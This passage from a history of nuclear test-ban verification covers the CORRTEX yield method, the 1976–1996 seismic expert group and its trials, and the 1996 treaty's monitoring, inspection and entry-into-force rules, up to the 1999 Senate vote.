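The Reagan administration wanted to renegotiate verification before ratifying the treaty, and it proposed a method called CORRTEX for all tests above a set size. It is a hydrodynamic method, so called because rock very close to a nuclear explosion behaves like a fluid. Workers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable past the bomb's depth. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes and short-circuits the cable. A recorder at the surface measures how much cable is left from moment to moment, which gives the radius of the shock wave over time. Analysts then fit a formula from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory:

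R = 6.29 × W^(1/3) × (t / W^(1/3))^0.475

R is the radius in metres, W the yield in kilotons (kt), and t the time since the explosion in milliseconds. After one millisecond, the shock from a 150 kt explosion has travelled about 15.1 metres and that from a 100 kt explosion about 14.1 metres. A one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable, hundreds of metres underground, therefore changes the estimated yield by about 50 kt.

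The formula also assumes a roughly spherical explosion in the kinds of rock where the United States had tested. For one small explosion in loose, dry sediment, it gave about 60 percent of the true yield. With a long canister, the position of the bomb inside could change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four.

For these reasons CORRTEX required extensive access. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, foreign specialists would spend about ten weeks at the site for each test. They would need rock samples and would have to examine the outside of the canister, which could reveal sensitive details of some weapons. Their cables would also pick up the explosion's electromagnetic pulse, and detailed analysis of the pulse could reveal something about the bomb's design. The host would have to limit the size of its canisters, a restriction American laboratories considered manageable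 for the tests they planned over the next few years.

Officials expected CORRTEX to measure yields to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kt. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismology could be as accurate once it was calibrated with explosions of known yield at the Soviet test site. CORRTEX could supply those yields and would not be needed after that.

### Why Washington preferred the cable

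Van der Vink and Paine argue that the administration promoted CORRTEX for political reasons. The method works only when the tester announces the explosion and lets the other side prepare, so it cannot detect a secret test and is useless for policing a comprehensive ban. They argue that years spent negotiating over it would postpone such a ban. Both were parties to the dispute, since van der Vink had directed the congressional study that officials attacked and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council. But they could cite Frank Gaffney, who opposed a ban and had just left a senior Pentagon post. He wrote in 1988 that officials who wanted to slow progress towards a ban regarded "the inherent limitations of CORRTEX" as virtues.

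The administration replied that its objection was technical. Robert Barker, the chief American negotiator on testing, told senators that seismologists had "no hard data" on Soviet yields, only extrapolations from distant sites. He had a point, because the seismic evidence for the bias was strong but indirect, and uncalibrated seismic estimates were less accurate than CORRTEX was expected to be. This was a good reason to measure one or two Soviet explosions on site, but a weaker one for measuring every large test that way. Officials also undermined their argument by turning down chances to collect the data they said they lacked. In 1987 the White House rejected a congressional proposal for 12 government seismic stations in the Soviet Union. The following June the administration told Congress that comparing such stations with CORRTEX would serve "no practical purpose".

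Cochran reports that in early 1987 Soviet scientists considered CORRTEX useful for measuring a country's own tests but unreliable against a cheater, because the measuring side depended on what the host told it about the rock and the placement of the bomb. The Soviet government nevertheless agreed that December to try it. A Soviet foreign ministry official later told Paine that his government had not wanted to offend the United States while seeking larger agreements on nuclear and conventional forces.

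### The joint experiment of 1988

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* recounts how specialists from the American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. They decided to test the methods against each other on two real explosions, one in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk, with both sides measuring at each site. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the 1988 Moscow summit records that the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, hoped to finish the new verification protocol before the explosions, but the protocol took two more years.

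The Nevada explosion took place in August 1988, with several dozen Soviet scientists present. Press reports put the CORRTEX readings at 155 to 163 kt, above the treaty limit. The State Department said the test had complied with the treaty. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations, whose methods American specialists had dismissed as unreliable, had measured the planned 140 kt.

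Neither figure proves much about the test, because a method with an accuracy factor of 1.3 can easily measure a 140 kt explosion as 160 kt. But the result did show that the preferred American method, like seismology, could make a lawful test look like a violation.

The Soviet explosion followed on 14 September. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, estimated its yield at 113 kt from combined P-wave and surface-wave data, using existing calibration curves.

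In 1959 the two delegations had drawn different magnitude formulas from the same few American explosions, and neither could prove the other wrong. In the joint experiment, each government measured the other's explosion at the test site, so it no longer had to accept a yield on trust. Once analysts know which magnitude corresponds to which yield at a site, they can also re-estimate the yields of earlier tests there. The Office of Technology Assessment thought it unlikely that Moscow would have offered this if it had been testing above the limit. In its February 1990 report to Congress, the administration no longer described violations as "likely" and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The experiment was probably not the only cause of the change in wording, since statistical studies at the Livermore laboratory had already found in 1987 that the Soviet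 record was consistent with the limit.

Scientists outside government gained less. The US government refused to release the yields of the Soviet joint test and of five earlier tests that Moscow had disclosed, although Cochran swore in a lawsuit that a Soviet deputy foreign minister had told him the Soviet side was willing to publish them. A Soviet journal helped somewhat by printing the yields of many older explosions. For four of these, a station in Norway had recorded a type of wave that travels through the Earth's crust. All four measurements agreed with the published yields to within 30 percent, the accuracy officials had predicted for CORRTEX, but the sample was small and nobody outside the Soviet Union had checked those yields.

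### The protocol of 1990

Under the new protocol, for any test with a planned yield above 50 kt, the other side could use cables, seismic stations inside the testing country, or both. A US government summary published by the National Security Archive calls the cable-based hydrodynamic method "US-preferred". For tests above 35 kt, inspectors could visit the site and gather their own data on test conditions. If a country carried out fewer than two tests above 50 kt in any of the first five years, the other could still use cables to measure two of its largest tests.

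The negotiators also dealt with tests that could produce misleading measurements. For a test above 50 kt with an unusual layout, the other side could demand a second explosion in a standard layout for comparison. No test above 35 kt could take place in a cavity larger than 20,000 cubic metres unless both sides had agreed how to verify it. A joint commission would handle disputes, and a working group would settle the schedule for each test.

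The Senate consented unanimously to ratification on 25 September 1990, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) credits the joint experiments with bringing about ratification. The experiments removed the main technical objection, but Van der Vink and Paine attribute the long delay mainly to disagreement in Washington over whether to limit testing at all. When the Bush administration submitted the treaty to the Senate, it said it would not consider further limits until the new arrangements had been in use for some unspecified time.

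The measuring rights applied only to tests from the end of June 1991, 200 days after the treaty entered into force. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990, so the United States never used the protocol to measure a Soviet explosion.

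## The Group of Scientific Experts, 1976 to 1996

The 1990 protocol let two governments measure each other's announced explosions. A comprehensive ban would bind many other countries, few of which could monitor the whole world for secret tests on their own. Seismologists from both blocs and from neutral countries had been working in Geneva since 1976 to design a shared network for this purpose.

### From occasional meetings to a standing group

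The disarmament conference in Geneva, which had grown out of the committee of eighteen nations, sometimes invited seismologists to advise it. On 10 July 1973 the experts discussed papers from Sweden, the United States, Canada, Japan and Italy, most of them on national research. Two young researchers at the Swedish defence research institute, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that such meetings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a group that worked continuously, with a steady agenda and a clear mandate from governments. Console, an Italian expert who attended the 1973 meeting and later joined the group, recounts this in *The GSE Story* (2025), relying partly on an account that Dahlman co-wrote.

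Sweden proposed terms of reference for the group on 22 April 1976. Canada gave them "belated and unenthusiastic support", according to an internal report, *Canada's Role in International Seismological Verification of a Comprehensive Test Ban* (Basham, 1976). Basham, a Canadian government seismologist who became one of the group's most active members, asked whether international cooperation would help to verify a ban at all, and whether discussing cooperation might be worthwhile even if it would not help.

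The conference created the group on 22 July 1976. Its official name, which mentioned measures to "detect and identify" seismic events, was usually shortened to the Group of Scientific Experts. Its mandate was to select a worldwide network from existing and planned seismic stations, work out how to transmit the data, and describe the centres that would process them, including the costs.

Governments appointed the experts. Any member of the conference could send them, and other countries could take part by invitation. Experts from 27 countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, India and both German states, attended at least one of the first four sessions. Ulf Ericsson of Sweden chaired the group until he died in November 1982, and Dahlman chaired it from February 1983 until its forty-fifth and last session in August 1996. Frode Ringdal of Norway was the group's scientific secretary.

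The group worked by consensus and sent the diplomats a progress report after each session. Members submitted more than 200 national studies for its third report, to the Conference on Disarmament (1984). Every expert had to accept the main text, while most of the national findings went into appendices as the views of individual countries. The consensus rule gave each government a veto over the group's conclusions, but it also meant that no government could later dismiss them as the work of the other side's scientists.

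### What the experts could not decide

In 1958 the experts had chosen the smallest explosion that the network had to identify, although governments should have made that choice. The new group did not have to make it. Its task was to help states with their "national verification", in which each government would judge the data for itself. *Report of the fourth meeting of the Ad Hoc Group* (Basham, 1977), then a confidential paper for Canadian officials, notes that the experts had never formally discussed how states might use the data to verify a treaty, and that the subject was outside their terms of reference. The United States still believed that verification would be inadequate without some form of on-site inspection, while the Soviet Union held that national technical means and an exchange of data would be enough. The group could continue its work without settling this dispute.

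The restriction made it hard for the experts to recommend new stations, because nobody had told them how sensitive the network should be. They calculated what several possible networks could detect and left governments to decide which was good enough.

They also had little authority over identification, despite the group's name. *Report of the Second Meeting of the Ad Hoc Group* (Basham, 1977) describes three ideas for an international data centre. The British convenor, Hal Thirlaway, wanted little more than an office that located events and passed on measurements. Canada wanted the centre to do a preliminary screening for earthquakes as well. Finnish and Norwegian experts seemed to imagine a powerful centre that would verify compliance by analysing all the available data. Under the American, British and Soviet positions, national agencies would make the final decision on what an event had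 been, and the Swedish experts admitted in private that this would be necessary.

The experts avoided yield almost entirely. At the first session the Americans argued strongly that the group should not discuss it, so the subject moved to an appendix. In 1977 the Swedish convenor removed every figure and table from the draft, along with the comparison of the American and Soviet test sites. American officials were then misjudging the difference between those sites when they estimated Soviet yields. Basham was sure that the Swedes had decided not to press anything controversial because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had begun private talks on a comprehensive ban.

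Political interests also influenced questions within the mandate. Several delegates said that one international data centre was technically enough. The Soviet delegation insisted on more than one, including one in the Soviet Union, and pointed out that the world's weather services had three main communication hubs. The group finally proposed several centres "in order to achieve a reliability acceptable to all". The Soviet experts also asked for a calculation that assumed every station was as good as a modern research observatory. Basham suspected they wanted an optimistic result to support their view that inspections were unnecessary. He thought the calculation was harmless as long as the report explained its limits.

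### Two levels of data

The group's most important design decision was to divide the data from each station into two levels. For Level I, analysts at the station or a national centre would report a few numbers for every signal they detected, such as its arrival time, amplitude and dominant frequency. In its first report, in 1978, the group called for eight measurements of a weak event and 52 of a strong one. Level II was the waveform, the full record of how the ground had moved, which a government could request through an international centre if an event looked interesting.

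This suited the communications of the time. In the early trials, countries sent Level I reports by telex, at about 80 bits a second, over the network that weather services used for exchanging observations. A station typically detected ten or more signals a day, so its daily report might contain a few hundred numbers. A digital seismometer taking 20 readings a second produces about 1.7 million numbers a day. Many stations still recorded on paper or analogue tape and could not easily have sent waveforms.

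The arrangement also let governments keep control of their records. Under Level I, a country shared its analysts' measurements but not the seismograms they came from. At the second session John Filson, an American expert, suggested that everyone send sample seismograms to Basham, who would measure the background noise at each station in the same way. Basham thought the suggestion was half serious and an attempt to obtain some Soviet seismograms. The Soviet expert, Ivan Passetchnik, replied that it would be far too much work for Basham. In the final scheme, only facilities authorised by governments could exchange waveforms, and they could request only waveforms from stations that the host country had offered for the network.

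Nobody elsewhere could check a Level I reading without asking for the waveform. If an analyst overlooked a weak signal or misread the start of a wave, the error went into the international centre's data. Taking the readings was also a lot of work. Swedish experts wanted extensive measurements to learn what ordinary earthquakes looked like in every region, while the Japanese warned that many stations would be overloaded. Basham estimated that Canada would need two staff-years and $60,000 a year for even a modest exchange.

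### The first trial, 1984

As early as March 1978, the group recommended a trial of the whole system. Its members had disagreed about the timing. Norway wanted to start planning immediately and have results by the end of that year. The Soviet Union proposed a trial with 45 to 50 stations and centres in Washington, Moscow and Melbourne, but only after a test-ban treaty had entered into force. Under the Soviet proposal, governments would have had to ratify the treaty before anyone knew whether its monitoring system worked.

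The first global trial took place in 1984 and was much narrower. The Group of Scientific Experts' Technical Test, later called GSETT-1, used only Level I data, most of which travelled over the weather network coordinated by the World Meteorological Organization. The organization had authorised regular seismic traffic from December 1983. The network had carried the messages well in smaller tests, but the group had almost no experience of transmissions from Africa, South America or Antarctica. Most good stations were in the northern hemisphere, and the group could not correct this by changing procedures.

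In August 1986 the Soviet Union, which had earlier resisted even a trial before a treaty, proposed exchanging Level II (waveform) data. The following year the group agreed that its second trial would include waveforms as well as measurements, and that the international centres would use both. These plans suggest that the experts had found measurements alone inadequate.

### The second trial, 1991

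The main phase of GSETT-2 ran from 22 April to 9 June 1991 and produced 42 consecutive days of data. Thirty-four countries contributed 60 stations. Twelve of the stations were arrays, groups of seismometers that together can also show the direction a signal came from. More than 100 people worked at national centres, which prepared the data and sent them to four experimental international centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and the Washington area. Basham coordinated the trial.

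The national centres sent about 500 megabytes in seven weeks over satellite links, computer networks and dial-up lines. A single telex line running continuously at 80 bits a second would have needed about 19 months to carry that much. Waveforms considerably improved the lists of events, especially the estimates of depth, although the weather network had trouble carrying them. Analysts at the international centres requested further records and found several hundred signals that were not in the original reports.

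The group had chosen in 1977 to use several centres for the sake of reliability, but the arrangement of four centres worked poorly in the trial. The centres exchanged their results every day to reconcile them, yet the group's preliminary report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991) shows that only about 40 percent of the events in the final bulletins had been reported by all four. Another 40 percent had been reported by fewer than three. A government asking whether an event had occurred could therefore get a different answer depending on which centre it asked.

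About 20 percent of the 65,000 reported signals also arrived after the deadline, and analysts could not match more than half of the signals to any event. The final bulletins were due within seven days but were usually a day or two late, and a few were more than two weeks late. About half the stations were in or around Europe, so the network recorded many European quarry blasts and missed much of the seismic activity in Africa and South America. The bulletins placed some larger earthquakes well away from the plate boundaries where such earthquakes normally occur, and the experts decided to re-evaluate these events before drawing seismological conclusions.

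The conference created the group to consider ways to "detect and identify" seismic events, but fifteen years later the group acknowledged that it had "not yet" addressed identification. The trial tested whether countries could collect, exchange and combine data. It did not show that they could tell a small nuclear explosion from an earthquake or a quarry blast.

### The third trial, from 1995

For GSETT-3 the experts replaced much of the design. They planned a single international data centre and, as of August 1994, a network of 58 "alpha" stations, later called primary stations, and 93 "beta" or auxiliary stations. The centre would use fast links, some of them continuous, to collect waveforms for its own analysts. It would retrieve records from auxiliary stations as needed, by telephone line or over the internet. National centres kept the stations running and could add information from their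 own networks, but the international bulletin no longer depended on each country's analysts to pick out the signals.

Full operation began on 1 January 1995, with the prototype centre in Arlington, Virginia. Ringdal (1996), in *Monitoring a CTBT*, wrote that the system had to handle about ten times as much data as any existing seismic monitoring system. The centre ran with only minor interruptions and issued bulletins every day. Console reports that it had listed 99,212 events, an average of more than 50 a day, by the time it closed in February 2000.

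The trial settled the argument over the number of centres. The experts concluded in their full report, the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996), that a single centre could acquire, archive and analyse the data expected under a treaty within the required time. Software found signals and grouped them into events more efficiently as the trial went on, but the experts, who had hoped to automate most of the processing, concluded that human analysts would always have to review the results. Estimates of depth and magnitude still needed improvement.

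Recruiting countries took much longer than the experts had expected, and many needed money or technical help from another participant. By August 1996, 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations had taken part, and 60 countries had contributed in some way. Coverage was again uneven. Only 38 of the 90 auxiliary stations were on the treaty's list of 120, though the experts had expected to pass most or all of them on to the treaty's network. Many of the others were in North America, Europe or Australia, where stations were plentiful, while the treaty's designers needed stations in regions with poor communications. The primary network was much closer to the plan, with 32 of the treaty's 50 primary stations already taking part.

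Ringdal reported that measured performance matched the theoretical predictions in regions with enough stations, which gave some confidence in the predictions for other regions. Location accuracy was less satisfactory. The group aimed for an uncertainty of no more than 1,000 square kilometres on every continent, twice the area that American negotiators had wanted inspectors to search in 1963. Reaching even that would take considerable calibration work. The experts also recommended stronger protection against lost or falsified data, and asked that independent outside specialists regularly evaluate the centre's work.

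### Twenty years of preparation

When negotiations on a comprehensive treaty began in 1994, the diplomats had a mandate to take the group's work into account, according to the text published by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation. In March the group sent them the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts* (1994), which contained a plan for seismic monitoring and the third trial. The diplomats based the treaty's seismic networks on the partial networks of that trial and on their own deliberations.

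The system was not quite finished when the talks opened. The group had completed two trials, but the second exposed serious faults, and the single centre did not begin full operation until a year later. But the negotiators in 1994 had much better evidence than those in 1958, who had relied on a single underground explosion. The group could observe how its network handled real earthquakes every day and change a design that performed badly. It had also trained people in many countries to run the equipment, and some of its members later worked for the treaty organisation.

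Thirteen years passed between the first recommendation of a comprehensive trial and the first full-scale exchange of waveforms. Part of the delay was technical, because in 1978 few stations could record digitally and long-distance links could not carry many waveforms. The Soviet reluctance to test the system before a treaty suggests that politics also caused some of it.

The group contributed little on other kinds of sensor because its mandate covered only seismic events. The planned treaty system would also monitor sound waves in the air and the oceans, and radioactive material. Ringdal thought seismic monitoring was the most developed of the four technologies largely because of the group's work. In its last progress report, the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport intérimaire à la Conférence du désarmement sur la quarante-cinquième session* (1996), the group wrote that the centre was only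 gradually adding data from the other three. The structure built for seismic data could accommodate these data, but the other networks had not been through two decades of trials.

A more political criticism is that the group gave governments a substitute for negotiating. Through most of the 1980s, governments could point to its sessions as progress while the United States resisted a comprehensive ban. VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), a briefing by a London verification organisation, instead credits the group with keeping the idea of a ban alive in those years, when there was "little or no political appetite" for a treaty. It also calls the group the only continuing multilateral dialogue on disarmament during the Cold War, which overlooks the chemical weapons talks in the same conference.

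The criticism would be stronger if there were signs that a government would have negotiated sooner without the group. The Reagan administration had its own reasons for opposing a ban and would probably have opposed one whether or not the group was meeting in Geneva. But the group could not remove the main obstacle. Its mandate excluded the question of whether verification would be adequate, so a government could take part in every trial and still maintain that no seismic network would be good enough.

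### A second group for nuclear disarmament

In 2017 VERTIC proposed a similar group for nuclear disarmament, to study how inspectors could confirm that a state had dismantled its warheads and accounted for the nuclear material. It planned four regional workshops on the idea. The first two, in Vienna and Pretoria, brought together 33 researchers, diplomats and officials from eleven countries. On 30 October it presented the results of its consultations at a seminar at UN headquarters in New York (VERTIC 2017).

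For the workshop participants, the main lesson of the test-ban group was that scientists can usefully prepare verification before governments are ready to negotiate. Dahlman had argued the same, adding that the group's formal link to the disarmament conference had allowed governments to commit experts and pay for stations. He had chaired the group and so was not a neutral judge, but the scale of the third trial supports his view.

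Participants wanted the new group to be "apolitical", with a mandate from the UN General Assembly so that every country would have a stake in it. The original group was not entirely apolitical, although VERTIC describes its scientific work as unconnected to political negotiations. Basham's confidential reports show Swedish experts dropping sensitive material because of the three-power talks, and the Soviet delegation insisting on a data centre in the Soviet Union. The group succeeded partly because its members could compromise on such points and test the results later.

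Disarmament verification is also a harder subject. Seismologists could test their network on earthquakes, which happen every day and whose records reveal few military secrets, but disarmament inspectors would need to examine warheads, materials and facilities that states keep secret. VERTIC acknowledged that the research would have to be much broader than the first group's, and the workshop participants said someone would first have to define which stage of disarmament the experts were meant to verify.

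VERTIC had hoped that a group of experts on nuclear disarmament verification could start in the early 2020s. Government specialists were still discussing the concept in the United Nations' *Final report of the Group of Governmental Experts*, completed in 2023. On 24 December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the proposed group by 164 votes to 1, with one abstention (UN General Assembly, *Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, 2024). The resolution left open how to set up the group and asked the Secretary-General to report on possible options (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 2025).

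Under a further resolution in 2025, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), the Secretary-General is to circulate the new group's report to all member states, and the Conference on Disarmament may "reflect on the report as appropriate". The first group had a closer connection to the conference, because its experts reported directly to it after every session.

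## The 1996 treaty: who measures, who judges and who inspects

When the Conference on Disarmament began negotiating a comprehensive treaty in January 1994, the seismologists in Geneva already had a network design to offer. Other technical experts worked out which sensors could cover the air and the oceans, and how many stations would be needed. The diplomats had to settle who would see the data, who would judge them and when inspectors could enter a country. ACRONYM's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) recounts that the five recognised nuclear powers made deals with each other on significant parts of the treaty's scope and verification, while non-aligned states tried to influence the preamble.

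Whether a government could use its own intelligence to accuse another remained a political question to the end. The United States had satellites and seismic stations that most countries lacked, and its negotiators wanted to rely on them. Chalmers and Wingo (2024), in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, write that some states wanted to exclude such information from inspection requests, and others wanted a different procedure for requests that used it. Neither view prevailed, and a request may rest on the international network, on national technical means or on both, as long as the state obtained its information in keeping with international law. The information has to be technical, so a spy's report would not be enough.

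The diplomats also argued about how many votes should be needed to approve an inspection. The chairman's draft of June 1996 required a simple majority of the 51-member Executive Council, which is 26 votes, while China wanted two-thirds, or 34. In August American and Chinese negotiators chose 30, halfway between the two, as a political compromise rather than on technical grounds.

The treaty settled the dispute over costs by dividing them between the organisation and the countries that host its stations. Members pay according to the United Nations scale of contributions, and a member that owes two full years' payments loses its vote (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 1996). The organisation pays to build and run most stations. For 120 auxiliary seismic stations, it pays only for upgrades, data transmission and protection against falsified data, and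 the host pays the running costs. This saved money because many of these stations already recorded earthquakes for other purposes, but it makes part of the network dependent on national science budgets.

### Four networks and one data centre

The treaty's protocol, printed in the treaty booklet of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization in Vienna, CTBTO (2023), specifies 321 monitoring stations.

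| Network | Stations | What the stations record |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | Ground waves, sent to the data centre without interruption |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | Ground waves, sent when the data centre asks for them |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles in the air and, at 40 stations to begin with, radioactive gases |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound in the air too low for people to hear |

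Eleven stations are enough for the oceans because sound travels thousands of kilometres through water with little loss. Six use underwater microphones, and five are seismic stations that pick up ocean sound after it has passed into the ground. The radionuclide stations can provide the strongest evidence because certain radioactive substances show that an explosion was nuclear, while ground waves may show only that something exploded. Noble gases such as xenon matter most for underground tests because they do not react with the rock and can seep out through cracks.

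The negotiators left out detectors for the electromagnetic pulse of an explosion and satellites, but the parties agreed to study whether to add them later. Each host country owns and operates its monitoring stations, under the authority of the organisation's Technical Secretariat.

The stations send their data to the secretariat's International Data Centre. Software and human analysts there combine the signals into lists of events and remove those that look natural or non-nuclear. They can use an event's depth and location, the relative size of its surface waves, and the direction of its first P-wave, which the experts of 1958 had relied on. The centre scores each event on how well it fits the screening criteria. Every member can get all the raw and processed data, so no government has to accept another's summary of the evidence.

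The centre does not say whether anyone has broken the treaty. Under the protocol, member states are responsible for final judgements about the nature of an event, and the centre's products are "without prejudice" to those judgements. Chalmers and Wingo contrast this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors must report non-compliance, and with the secretariat of the chemical weapons treaty, which must tell its council about any doubts over compliance.

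The arrangement spares the analysts the kind of political judgment that the experts of 1958 had to make. But many countries have few seismologists and could end up following whichever large power they trust. The treaty partly addresses this by letting a government ask the centre to apply the government's own screening criteria or to help find the source of a particular event. Other members can see the result, but it counts as the work of the government that asked for it.

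### From a suspicious signal to an inspection

A government that suspects a violation should first try to resolve the matter by consultation "whenever possible", but it can request an inspection without doing so. It can question the other state directly, and that state must answer within 48 hours. It can ask the Director-General, who heads the secretariat, for relevant information. It can also question the other state through the Executive Council, which has 24 hours to forward the question and another 24 to return the answer, so the exchange takes at most 96 hours. Chalmers and Wingo warn that governments have never agreed on how much consultation is enough, and that a state could misuse the publicity created by a formal request.

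States may also voluntarily notify the organisation of large chemical explosions, such as mining blasts. This lets analysts rule out some events without accusing anyone, and a blast of known size and position helps them calibrate nearby stations.

If doubts remain, any member can request an on-site inspection, and the following limits apply.

| Step | Time limit | Votes of the Council's 51 members |
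|---|---|---|
| The Director-General informs the suspected state | 6 hours after the request | None |
| The suspected state explains the event | 72 hours after the Director-General asks | None |
| The Council decides on the inspection | 96 hours after the request | 30 to approve |
| Inspectors arrive in the country | 6 days after the request | None |
| Inspectors report on their progress | 25 days after approval | 26 to stop the inspection |
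| Inspectors ask to drill | The Council decides within 72 hours | 26 to approve |
| The inspection ends | 60 days after approval | 26 to extend it by up to 70 days |

The Soviet Union demanded a veto in 1958, but no member of the Council has one. Approving an inspection takes 30 votes in favour from the 51 members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, and 22 members can block a request by not supporting it. The Council's seats are divided among six regions, and at least a third of each region's seats go to states chosen mainly for their nuclear capabilities. A large power therefore has a good chance of being on the Council when it decides. Once inspectors are in the country, their work continues unless 26 members vote to stop it.

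The inspectors may search one continuous area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, no more than 50 kilometres across in any direction. The Group of Scientific Experts hoped to narrow an explosion's location to an area of the same size. If the error is larger, the explosion could lie outside the search area. The team can have at most 40 members in the country, except during drilling, and none can be from the requesting or the inspected state. The inspected state can restrict access to sensitive places, but must then make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it has complied with the treaty.

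The deadlines are short because the evidence fades. Xenon-133, one of the most useful gases, has a half-life of about five days, so slightly less than half remains when inspectors arrive on the sixth day, and almost none after two months.

The inspectors report facts, and the Council then considers whether anyone has violated the treaty and whether the request was an abuse. If the Council rejects a request as frivolous, it can decide to make the requesting state pay for the preparations or to suspend that state's right to ask for inspections. The Conference of the States Parties, where all the members meet, can decide to suspend a violator's rights, recommend collective measures or refer the case to the United Nations.

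### What "zero yield" means

The treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define a nuclear explosion. Early in the talks the nuclear powers wanted to exempt small tests but could not agree on a limit. The limits they favored ranged from about two kilograms of TNT equivalent to more than a hundred tons. In August 1995 France and the United States accepted a ban with no permitted yield, and the other nuclear powers followed.

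Taken literally, a yield of zero is impossible, because some atoms in any piece of plutonium are always splitting. De Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy*, explain the interpretation that the United States proposed and that other nuclear-armed states have largely followed. It forbids a self-sustaining chain reaction. When a plutonium atom splits it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The number of neutrons, N, changes according to

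dN/dt = αN

where t is time and α depends on the mass, density and surroundings of the plutonium. If α is negative, each chain of fissions dies out and the experiment is subcritical, which the interpretation allows. If α becomes positive even for an instant, the reaction grows exponentially and the experiment is supercritical, which it forbids. Laboratories squeeze plutonium with chemical explosive in order to study it, and this raises α. They have to stop short of zero.

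The line therefore depends on the sign of α, but instruments outside the laboratory respond to energy. A subcritical experiment also releases some fission energy, and a slightly supercritical one may release no more than a few grams of TNT would. The chemical explosive can easily release more energy than the plutonium. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues put the worldwide detection limit of the treaty's network at about 100 tons of TNT, which is 100,000 times the energy of a one-kilogram test, with lower limits in some regions. Better seismometers would lower these limits, but even a perfect one could not show which side of the line a tiny experiment fell on. Sealed steel vessels also keep the debris from reaching the radionuclide stations.

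A laboratory can cross the line by mistake. The neutron population grows exponentially, so only about 17 more doublings separate a test with a one-kilogram yield from one with a 100-ton yield. Chalmers and Wingo cite a declassified American intelligence report of a very small Chinese experiment that went out of control in 1993.

Chalmers and Wingo think a test equal to a few tens of kilograms of TNT might help a cheating state recheck an old weapon design, but major advances would probably take larger tests, which the network is likely to detect. The network can satisfy a government that worries mainly about new types of weapon, but not one that wants proof of full compliance.

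### How 44 countries came to hold a veto

The treaty enters into force 180 days after the last of 44 named states ratifies it. These are the members of the Conference on Disarmament that took part in its 1996 session and had nuclear power or research reactors. The negotiators chose this formula because several governments, including Britain, China and Russia, would not accept a ban that left India, Israel and Pakistan free to test.

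India announced in June 1996 that it would not sign, mainly because the nuclear powers refused to commit to a timetable for disarmament. It also objected to a rule that put pressure on it to join. The conference worked by consensus, and as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts, the negotiations ended on 9 August without unanimity. India then blocked the conference from adopting the text or sending it to New York.

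Australia bypassed the block by submitting the identical text directly to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. The Assembly had said in December 1995 that it was ready to take up a treaty, according to *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), an archived State Department collection of the documents. The Assembly adopted the text on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against. Bill Clinton signed the treaty two weeks later, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

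Australia's manoeuvre saved the text but could not change the entry-into-force rule. The parties cannot amend that rule, because the treaty's amendment procedure applies only after it enters into force. The states that have ratified may meet to discuss how to speed up entry into force, but they cannot waive the list. Patricia Lewis, then director of the UN's disarmament research institute, wrote in her foreword to Johnson (2009), *Unfinished Business*, that states had accepted such burdens because they believed they could not otherwise agree on a treaty. They may have been right, but it is odd that any of the 44 can prevent inspections from ever beginning when no state can veto an individual inspection.

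At the end of 2008, nine of the 44 states had not ratified. The number fell to eight, then returned to nine when Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Of these nine, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not.

### The Senate vote of 1999

The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48; ratification needed a two-thirds majority in favour. Corden, in a 2013 article for the American Physical Society, describes hurried hearings and three days of debate. Senators doubted the treaty's overall value and whether the United States could keep its weapons reliable without testing. They also asked whether anyone could verify the treaty and what a cheater might gain from undetected tests.

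Opponents pointed out that the network could not detect very small tests, and that a state might muffle a larger one in a cavity. They also feared that 22 members of the Council could block the inspection of a violator. Supporters replied that American national technical means would add to the international network, and that any tests still undetectable were too small to threaten the United States.

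Two later reviews by the National Academies, in 2002 and 2012, dealt with the technical part of this argument. In the second, the National Research Council expressed the network's detection capability as a probability. Drawing on that review, Chalmers and Wingo write that a state would have to keep its test below 100 tons to have a 90 percent chance of evading the seismic network. Corden reports that even a test in a cavity would have to stay below 1 kt to keep the risk of detection by the international and other open networks at 10 percent or less. American national technical means would probably raise that risk.

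A government's risk of being caught grows with each test. If each test has an independent 10 percent chance of being detected, the chance that the network detects at least one of five is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent. The committee thought that Russia or China would need several multi-kiloton tests before deploying new strategic weapons outside their test experience, and that such tests should be detectable.

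Corden finds this technical case for ratification persuasive. But he observes that as instruments improved, people came to expect effective verification to detect ever smaller signals. The Obama administration meant to bring the treaty back to the Senate, but the Senate has never voted on it again.

### Running the network before the treaty exists

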